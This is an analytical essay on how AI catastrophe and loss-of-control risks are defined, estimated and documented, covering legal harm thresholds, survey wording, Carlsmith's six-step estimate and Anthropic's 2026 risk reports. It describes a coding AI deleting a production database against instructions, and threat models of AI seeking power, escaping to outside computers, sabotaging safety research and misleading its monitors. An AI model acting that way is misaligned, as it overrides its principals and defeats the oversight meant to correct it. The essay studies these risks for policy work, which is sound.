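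In one real case, a coding AI deleted a company's entire production database after users had explicitly told it to change nothing. The case arguably meets the European definition, because the users could not reliably direct the AI, but it does not meet the other, because they had no trouble regaining control. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a broader definition than either. It includes an AI system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", which, read literally, describes something that happens every day.

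People can also lose control without any AI system resisting them. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes a passive form, in which people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complex, or because they trust it too much. In the active form, the AI system undermines human control. A catalogue that includes only the active form would leave out the case of a government that gradually handed its decisions to software nobody understood.

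Since definitions did not settle the matter, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. They kept the 12 for which they could estimate an economic cost. Four of these end in human extinction, two in pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The others involve war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

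From these, they propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to stop. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They put the line between the first two at $1.4 billion, a figure from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, argues that each degree calls for different legal duties, and that confusing them leads people to overreact to small failures and prepare poorly for large ones.

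The three degrees are clearly better than a single vague term, but the method behind them is weaker than it looks. The researchers plot the scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, yet they use the same dollar estimate for both. A brief disaster and a lasting one that cost the same would therefore occupy the same point on the chart.

Measuring harm in dollars also affected which scenarios the researchers included. They note that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easy to calculate. They left out human disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer decide their own future, because it was too uncertain. Yet their upper boundary is existential catastrophe, for which they cite Ord, whose definition includes permanent dystopias. A world run forever by AI systems, with a thriving economy but no say for humans, might show no economic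 loss.

### Britain's AI entries

The British government's 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* lists AI as a chronic risk in a four-page entry, with no score for likelihood or impact. The government says chronic risks are too systemic and enduring for its usual probability-based assessment to work well. Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how each risk might affect others.

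The entry names many harms:

- biased or harmful outputs, and attackers who corrupt an AI system's training data
- loss of privacy and breaches of copyright
- disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse material
- cyberattacks, and help for people designing biological weapons
- job losses, lower tax revenue and greater inequality
- higher energy use
- an arms race between countries

It does not name loss of human control. The nearest it comes is a remark that progress in AI may outpace safety measures.

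Officials elsewhere in government had considered the risk of losing control of AI. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, spoke of future AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. The AI Security Institute, which the 2025 entry lists among its examples of mitigation, has one team working on control and another on making AI systems follow human intentions. In February 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that the science and technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios. The public entry is therefore not a reliable account of the AI risks that worry the government.

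The entry does not give probabilities or even a rough ranking of the harms it lists, so a reader cannot tell whether officials consider biased hiring software or AI-designed pathogens the more serious problem. Officials can defend the lack of a probability for "impacts from AI" as a whole, because a figure for something so broad would mean very little, but most of the harms in the entry are narrower.

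The 2026 National Risk Register treats AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for each risk must give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect it. The UK government says AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Defence Online (2026) reports that the edition added seven risks. None has AI in its title, but they include a cyberattack on water infrastructure, another on data infrastructure, and interference in democracy, all of which AI could make easier.

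This approach suits emergency planners, but it makes the total effect of AI hard to see. Suppose AI raises the two-year chance of each of ten independent attacks from 3% to 4.5%. Every attack stays in the 1–5% band, so the matrix looks the same, even though the chance of at least one attack has risen from 26% to 37%.

### Harm thresholds in law

Legislators have to define risks more precisely than risk analysts do, because companies must know what to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

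The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The legislature and the governor later agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

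A threshold that can be met by either a number of deaths or a financial loss implies a monetary value per death, and so do the bands in the British register. These values differ enormously. The table includes the cost of extinction that Stix and colleagues used for the top of their scale.

| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's catastrophic risk | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
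| Top impact band in the British register | 1,000 dead | £10 billion | £10 million |
| Catastrophe in the 272-expert study | 1 million dead | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Extinction in the Apollo Research study | 8.3 billion dead | $550 trillion | $66,000 |

Probably nobody chose these rates deliberately. But at California's rate, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $20 trillion, 200 times the loss that Saeri and colleagues treat as equally catastrophic. If the economic threshold had been $20 trillion, the experts might well have given much lower probabilities for risks whose main harm is economic.

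California's definition leaves out most of the repository's 24 subdomains. Discrimination, loss of privacy and concentrated power rarely kill people in a single incident or destroy property. The definition also excludes harm that builds up case by case. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves over a year, each death would be a separate incident. It also excludes an AI system that escapes its developer's control and copies itself to other computers without yet hurting anyone, unless the developer could foresee that it might cause harm on the required scale.

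Legislators had reasons to draw the line there, since other laws already deal with discrimination and privacy, and a short list of extreme harms is easier to enforce. SB 53 also has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Developers must report a loss of control that injures one person and, in some circumstances, a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring.

The EU code of practice names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It sets no threshold of deaths or dollars for these risks. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. This approach covers harms that California omits, such as a campaign that distorts an election without injuring anyone, but it also gives developers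 more room to decide that a risk is too small to matter.

### Insurance without a loss history

Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses from Verisk that remove claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause that would exclude almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management cover. An insurer may exclude a risk because it cannot work out a price, so these clauses are not evidence that insurers expect a disaster.

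Other companies sell insurance against AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. For example, a chatbot's share of correct answers might fall from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

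Insurers can price this kind of cover without a long claims history because they can test the product. If a tool makes an error in one of every 1,000 cases, handles 100,000 cases a year and costs its owner $500 per error, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. The estimate will hold as long as the tool and its users stay roughly the same.

One failure that affects many customers is much harder to model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If all the companies use the same underlying model and any failure hits all of them at once, the average annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion in one year out of 100.

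A catastrophe model for AI would need to estimate how often such shared failures happen, and past insurance claims are little help. Developers replace their models every few months, so last year's errors may not recur and new ones may appear. When AI does cause a loss, the insurer may record it as fraud, professional negligence or a cyberattack. Courts have also decided few cases on whether the developer, the business using the AI or its customer should pay.

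Modellers can start with the parts that are easier to observe, such as which companies depend on which AI provider and what their AI agents have permission to do. They will have to rely on expert judgment, as terrorism modellers did after 2001, to estimate the yearly rate of a large shared failure.

### How the wording of a survey changes the answer

People who want a probability of AI catastrophe often turn to surveys. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked them in three ways about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

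| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" causing this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 14.4% |

The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The groups who answered each version were not identical, which may explain part of the difference. People also tend to judge an event more probable when the question names a cause, because the cause makes the event easier to imagine. Anyone who quotes "5%" or "10%" from this survey is therefore also choosing between two wordings of the question.

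The same survey found that wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Both forecasts predate much of the recent progress in AI, but the 69-year gap still shows that wording matters, since an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

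Estimates also depend on how large a disaster must be to count as a catastrophe. The experts in the 2025 Delphi study gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, and the estimates by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Either set of results could be reported as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The participants were different, but the definition probably explains much of the gap.

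The Delphi experts also ranked the risks differently when asked which three they were "most concerned about causing harm". Overreliance on AI came eighth for concern but only 20th for severity. The different wording may not fully explain this, because all the experts answered the question about concern, whereas only specialists rated each risk's severity. Some experts may also have been thinking of harms that the severity scale did not capture.

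Polls of the public show a similar pattern. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of American adults agreed, and 26% disagreed, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But when it asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% chose AI, against 42% for nuclear war. The two results are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention without being the most likely cause of extinction. Even so, opposing campaigners could each cite a different result to argue over whether the public is alarmed about AI.

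## What a documented AI risk estimate should contain

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI is easier to scrutinize than a survey median, which gives readers little more than a number. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and explains the probability of each. He produced the estimate in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. It is unusually well explained, but readers still have to guess at some of its assumptions, so it helps show what a record should include.

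### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about AI systems that can make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy. Carlsmith worries that a system with the wrong goals would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and would resist people who tried to stop it. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

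| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
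| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't involve every step. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new probabilities for the steps. Faster AI progress alone could not explain the change, since the total would be only 7.9% even if step 1 were certain. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about a later step, or about disasters that skip one, but readers can't tell which. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy "the entire future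 of the human species". That estimate has no end date, so it is hard to compare with either earlier figure.

### The moral judgment in step six

The first five steps are predictions. Step 6 is about whether losing power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines loosely as a drastic fall in the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. The answer depends partly on facts, such as whether the AI systems in charge would be conscious, but mostly on what makes a future good.

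Carlsmith admits to not having thought much about this step. Carlsmith doubts one reason for optimism, that all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to share the right goals, because making a program better at losing chess games on purpose would not lead it to start trying to win. But Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may one day have just claims to political rights, and that sharing power with them may turn out to be right. Carlsmith objects to systems that force such an arrangement on humanity before people have had time to think about it.

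Someone who accepts the first five probabilities but gives the last step 50% gets a total of 2.7%. Someone who thinks permanently losing self-government would be a catastrophe however well the AI systems ruled would give the last step 100% and get 5.4%. These two could agree about everything AI systems will do. A catalogue could avoid taking sides by publishing the 5.4% chance of disempowerment and letting readers supply the last probability themselves.

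### Twelve items and the reasons for them

A reader who wants to check an estimate, compare it with another or try different assumptions needs at least the following information.

1. The outcome and its threshold. Carlsmith's steps give a 13.5% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, a 5.4% chance of disempowerment and a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe. A journalist could call any of them the risk of an AI disaster.
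2. Whose harm counts. An estimate may cover one country's citizens, everyone alive, later generations or AI systems themselves.
3. The time window. A 5% chance by 2030 is far more alarming than a 5% chance by 2070. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has the same figure as Carlsmith's revision, but a different outcome and no date.
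4. The conditions assumed about development and safeguards. If an estimate already allows for new laws, a government that reads it as the risk of doing nothing will underestimate the danger.
5. The evidence for each step. A 65% based on hundreds of cases looks the same in a multiplication as a 65% based on a hunch. Beard and colleagues point out that even someone who gives a subjective probability has to set out reasons, so that others can challenge them.
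6. The method of combining judgments, which can change the total severalfold.
7. The weights and discount rate, either of which can change a ranking. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts who foresaw several kinds of harm had to use the highest severity level among them. A risk that was catastrophic in one way therefore scored the same as one that was catastrophic in every way.
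8. The decision rule. Without one, nobody can tell whether a 5% risk supports a ban, an insurance requirement or more research.
9. Results under rival assumptions, such as the 2.7% and 5.4% above.
10. Dissent, since a median alone does not show how far apart the answers were.
11. The authors' interests, including money, careers and friendships.
12. What would prompt a revision. If authors name the findings that would raise or lower their estimate, others can check later whether they kept their word. Otherwise almost any event can seem to confirm what they already thought.

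To illustrate item 6, suppose the true probability of each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. Each averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the true risk is probably below 10%. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty is this wide, and arrives at about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. In the essay's forum discussion, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means. A government calculating expected deaths would normally want the mean, because most of the expected harm is in the 81% case.

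The number of steps also affects the estimate. If people avoid giving any step more than 90%, a ten-step argument can't exceed 35%. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which gave 4.6%, close to the original estimate. Carlsmith concedes that the check is weak for someone already used to thinking in six steps.

### The record for Carlsmith's estimate

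| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome and threshold | AI systems permanently disempower nearly all humans, against human intentions, and this drastically lowers the value of the future |
| Whose harm counts | Humanity and its long-term future; AI systems may matter morally, but Carlsmith mostly sets them aside |
| Time window | 2021 to 2070 |
| Conditions assumed | No fixed scenario; the probabilities allow for warning incidents, regulation and commercial competition |
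| Evidence | Forecasts of AI progress for step 1; mainly conceptual argument and analogy for steps 2 to 5; a short moral discussion for step 6 |
| Method of combining | Multiplies one person's conditional probabilities; checks them against reworded versions |
| Weights and discount rate | None given |
| Decision rule | None given |
| Rival assumptions | About 1% with low estimates for the steps and 40% with high ones |
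| Dissent | Carlsmith discusses objections, and later published reviewers' own totals, which ranged from far below 1% to more than 50% |
| Interests | Worked for a funder of AI risk research; most friends and colleagues share the concern |
| What would prompt revision | No list of findings, though Carlsmith would worry much less if a step proved false |

Some of the gaps are harmless. A researcher who estimates a probability doesn't need a decision rule, although anyone who uses the estimate to set policy does. The missing discount rate could affect the estimate itself, because step 6 depends on the value of the long-term future, and someone who discounted that future heavily might give the step a lower probability.

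The entry on conditions is the most serious problem. Carlsmith gives step 4 only 65% partly because smaller accidents would probably come first and people would respond to them. The 5% therefore already assumes a good deal of future caution, though Carlsmith does not say how much. If politicians relaxed because 5% sounded low, they might remove some of the caution that the estimate assumes.

Others can add to a record laid out this way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises one by one and marks those it examines, so readers can see which steps its evidence bears on.

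### IPCC terms, NUSAP and safety cases

Specialists in other fields have documented uncertain judgments for decades, and each of their methods covers part of the list.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed terms for likelihood in its reports. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The IPCC rates confidence in a finding separately, from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how far specialists agree. In these terms, Carlsmith's original estimate would be "very unlikely", probably with low confidence. Readers could tell from the confidence rating that the figure might easily change, but the likelihood term would be less useful, since it covers both one chance in 20 and one in 10,000. David Budescu and colleagues found in experiments that readers take the IPCC's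 terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, and that printing the numbers beside the words helps.

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a fuller notation in 1990. They called it NUSAP, for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Pedigree describes how people produced the number, with scores from 0 to 4 on several criteria. For data, experiments score 4 and educated guesses score 1. For agreement among colleagues, a 4 means that only cranks object and a 2 means that there are competing schools. Carlsmith's estimate might look like this:

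- Numeral: 5
- Unit: per cent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070
- Spread: 1 to 40
- Assessment: "highly-unstable, subjective", in Carlsmith's words
- Pedigree: 1 for data, 2 for agreement

Those pedigree scores would show readers that the figure rests on weaker evidence than an astronomer's estimate of asteroid impacts. But the scores are themselves judgments, and NUSAP does not cover whose harm counts, the decision rule or the authors' interests.

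Engineers in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim rests on smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so a critic can look for the weakest. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on all six steps, so a developer could answer it with a safety case showing that one of them fails, for example because its AI cannot plan well enough to seek power. Under its policy in early 2026, the AI developer Anthropic would have to make a similar argument once its models could do enough AI research by themselves. This "affirmative case" would have to show that the company had identified and mitigated the main risks from misaligned goals (Anthropic, 2026).

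The weakness of safety cases is that people who have to prove something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe.

Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, have started to build AI risk models that resemble an insurer's. They divide a cyberattack into stages and ask experts how an AI system with a given test score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. A simulation then combines the answers and keeps the uncertainty in each. When a new system gets a higher score, anyone can trace how the estimate changes. The method suits cyberattacks because ordinary attacks provide a baseline, which nobody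 has for Carlsmith's step 5.

Analysts can also document a risk without probabilities. In *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from safety engineering that begins by naming the losses to prevent, from extinction to economic collapse. Analysts then map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how that control could fail, even if every component works as intended. Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers think traditional probabilistic methods cannot handle loss of control in complex systems. Their method makes the outcome and its causes very clear, but a funder with one grant cannot use it to determine which of two failures is more likely.

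### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of how AI companies now document their own risks. The report covers misaligned AI, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis on the forum LessWrong.

The section on misalignment clearly defines the danger, which is that an AI system with access to an organisation's computers or decisions would tamper with them in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, escaping to outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments. The list leaves out mass unemployment and misinformation. The models covered are those that existed on 15 July 2026, including Model 2, which is for internal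 use only.

Anthropic also explains how it combines its judgments. It separates misalignment it already knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and splits the second kind by whether it would affect a model's behaviour widely or only in certain situations. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether safeguards would fail. Anthropic had announced in February that its risk reports would "quantify risk", but it gives these ratings in words. Known misalignment is certain to exist, since Anthropic has seen examples, but the company rates the expected harm as low. It rates widespread hidden misalignment as "very unlikely", and the analysis on LessWrong finds no rating for the harm this would do. Readers can allow for that omission by assuming the worst, but they can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as they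 can multiply Carlsmith's percentages.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to mislead the people and software monitoring them. If that is true, Anthropic not having seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Suppose the chance of severe hidden misalignment was 10% before testing. If the tests would detect it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would detect it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 7%. The detection rate matters as much as the clean result, so a complete record would include at least a rough estimate of it.

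Anthropic does well at revising its risk estimates. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and by August 2026 the company had raised its rating to low. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Anthropic's later report also downgrades a safety verdict from February. The bioweapon filters on contractor chats had been off for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

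Small corrections can matter too. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* in April 2026 and three days later added a note that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system against attack, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have had too much confidence in the monitoring. The dated change log allowed people who had already cited the document to see what had changed.

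Comparing one edition with the next takes some care. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) calls the first threat "sabotage", while the August edition calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The company also changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The August edition lists these changes near the beginning, so readers can at least see that the same model might be judged differently under the new thresholds.

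The report lists its own limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors of logic but is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's AI systems can be trusted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the review, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls such reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

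Anthropic has a great deal of money at stake. It raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, three months after the report, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks also have a position in the dispute, because their employer, the Center for AI Safety, had led a public statement criticising the company. Employees who assess the risks may own shares that would lose value if they recommended stopping. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, disclosed this conflict of interest and accepted it "for now". A risk report could also disclose it by stating how many of its authors hold shares.

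The decision rule is harder to document. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds, and the contents list in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the August report has a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier of AI. A company may reasonably weigh benefits against risks, but people outside it bear many of the risks, and they can judge the trade-off only if the company states how much risk it would accept for how much benefit.

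### False precision

Critics object that multiplying six guesses makes the result look like a measurement. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40%, and the remark that the central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with mood, support this objection. More data would not necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that a trend in deaths from today's AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but would be of little use for judging the future systems that people worry about.

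People can also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a figure many people would call terrifying.

These are good reasons to round the figures and print the range beside them, but weaker reasons to replace them with words, because vague words hide the same guesses. If Carlsmith had written that disempowerment was "very likely" to be a catastrophe, nobody could have calculated that a different moral view cuts the total nearly in half.

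### Secrecy and cost

Some details of an AI risk assessment are dangerous to publish. A company that explained exactly how its monitoring fails, or which laboratory tasks its model had helped with, could assist the people it wants to stop. Most of the twelve items, such as a time window, a decision rule or a list of shareholders among the authors, can be published without this risk.

When some evidence must stay secret, authors can at least state whether it affected the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they know how much they are taking on trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on what the company's reports may redact.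 Without such rules, a company could easily redact embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous.

The record for Carlsmith's estimate fits on a page. It is fair to object to the effort a 186-page report takes, since few small organisations could write one and few people will read it. Most of the effort goes into gathering evidence, and an author who has very little can say so in a sentence. It makes sense to demand more from a company about to release a powerful model than from a researcher writing a blog post.

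### Are AI risk probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think better documentation would not make these probabilities reliable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic. One is to count similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing like AI extinction has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, which is partly possible for asteroids because they obey known physics. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

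Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show whose judgment to trust. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives an estimate below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. A 95% chance of showing that the first was better would require about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that real estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting.

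Their main concern is political. They argue that a liberal government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials ban the open release of AI models, they owe the companies and researchers harmed by the ban a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition.

This argument is persuasive against bare numbers, since a survey median should not be enough to justify a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop forecasting. Most of the twelve items provide that explanation. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people hold forecasters to account and can complement scenarios. Accountability is a strong argument for forecasts of AI progress over the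 next few years, but a weaker one for forecasts of extinction, where nobody can check the result.

A government can sometimes use unreliable probabilities without deciding which to believe. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, and officials value avoiding extinction at $100 trillion. The safeguard is worth up to $38 billion at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and up to $300 billion at the AI specialists' 3%. The choice of forecaster matters only if the cost falls between those two amounts. Officials could approve a $10 billion programme or reject a $1 trillion one using either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that even 0.38% may be a vast overestimate, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, but some safeguards are justified only if the risk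 is more than negligible.

A commenter on their essay also objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or, as they also claim, that it would probably increase the danger. Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. With asteroids, one can ask what would happen if people did nothing. But companies make AI more controllable as part of making it useful, so there is no obvious "no safeguards" case to compare a policy with. An author can at best describe one set of conditions precisely and estimate the risk under those.

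Narayanan and Kapoor examine why forecasters might exaggerate the risk and deliberately leave aside why they might underestimate it. They explain that the burden of justifying probabilities with evidence falls on people who want to restrict freedom. This is the kind of judgment Rudner described, since it treats a needless restriction as a worse error than a missed danger. Many people would agree with it for a ban on open models, but fewer might for a short delay for safety tests. Someone who thinks developers are imposing a risk on everyone else would put the burden on the developers.

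## Who can challenge a risk assessment, and by what procedure

A record that lists every assumption lets readers see where they disagree with an assessor. To change the result, they also need access to the evidence, a recognised right to have their objections considered, and an assessor who is required to respond.

Before COVID-19, British officials estimated in their public risk register that an emerging infectious disease could kill up to 100 people. By 2017, academic papers were warning that diseases other than influenza could kill millions. But a virologist who thought the official estimate was far too low could not see the classified reasoning behind it and had no formal way to make officials defend it. Hilton still credits the register for being public, since outsiders could later criticise the estimate only because officials had published it.

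When an American agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency proposes a regulation, it normally has to explain its reasoning, accept comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. If it doesn't, a court can strike the regulation down. The British register has no comparable procedure, perhaps because a register does not itself restrict anybody.

### Ranking risks at an imaginary school

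Officials might doubt that lay people would use such rights well. Keith Florig, Kara Morgan, Granger Morgan and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a method of ranking risks by deliberation and published the first tests in 2001. They invented a middle school whose pupils faced 22 dangers, including bus crashes, team sports, asbestos and lightning. For each danger they wrote a summary sheet in a standard format, covering expected deaths and injuries, the risk to the most endangered pupil, how many could die in one incident and how well scientists understood the danger.

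The ranking itself had several steps:

1. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks directly.
2. Each then decides how much weight to give each attribute, such as deaths or scientific uncertainty, and the researchers calculate the ranking those weights imply.
3. Participants compare the two rankings and revise their own.
4. Small groups discuss the risks and agree on a joint ranking, using both methods again.
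5. Everyone ranks the risks once more in private, which helps to show whether anyone had merely given way to the group.

The comparison in step 3 checks each person's reasoning. Someone who gives deaths most of the weight but ranks a rarely fatal danger first has either misread a sheet or cares about something the weights don't include.

The researchers tested the method with 218 risk managers. The direct and calculated rankings matched reasonably well, for individuals and for groups. Different groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most, though agreement was weaker for one subset of the risks. Participants said they were very satisfied with the discussions and the results.

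In 2004, Henry Willis, who later led RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risks, and colleagues ran a more relevant test, with lay people instead of risk managers. They asked 23 members of the public to rank ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, this time including damage to nature. The participants' rankings were about as consistent as the managers' had been, and participants agreed with one another more by the end. They also supported using the method to advise on real decisions. Russell Lundberg and Willis later adapted it to ten homeland-security hazards, including pandemic influenza and a terrorist nuclear explosion.

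The sample was only 23 people, and their rising agreement could have come from social pressure as well as better understanding. The results are still decent evidence that ordinary people can apply their own values consistently to a set of hazards when they have time and clear materials. They are much weaker evidence that lay people could spot a mistake in the materials, because the experts had already chosen the hazards, attributes and numbers.

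That limit matters more for existential risks than for school buses. The chance of extinction given on a sheet about engineered pathogens could differ by a factor of 100, depending on whether its author trusted the experts or the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The author's choice might then affect the ranking more than the readers' own judgments.

### Outside reviews of the British assessment

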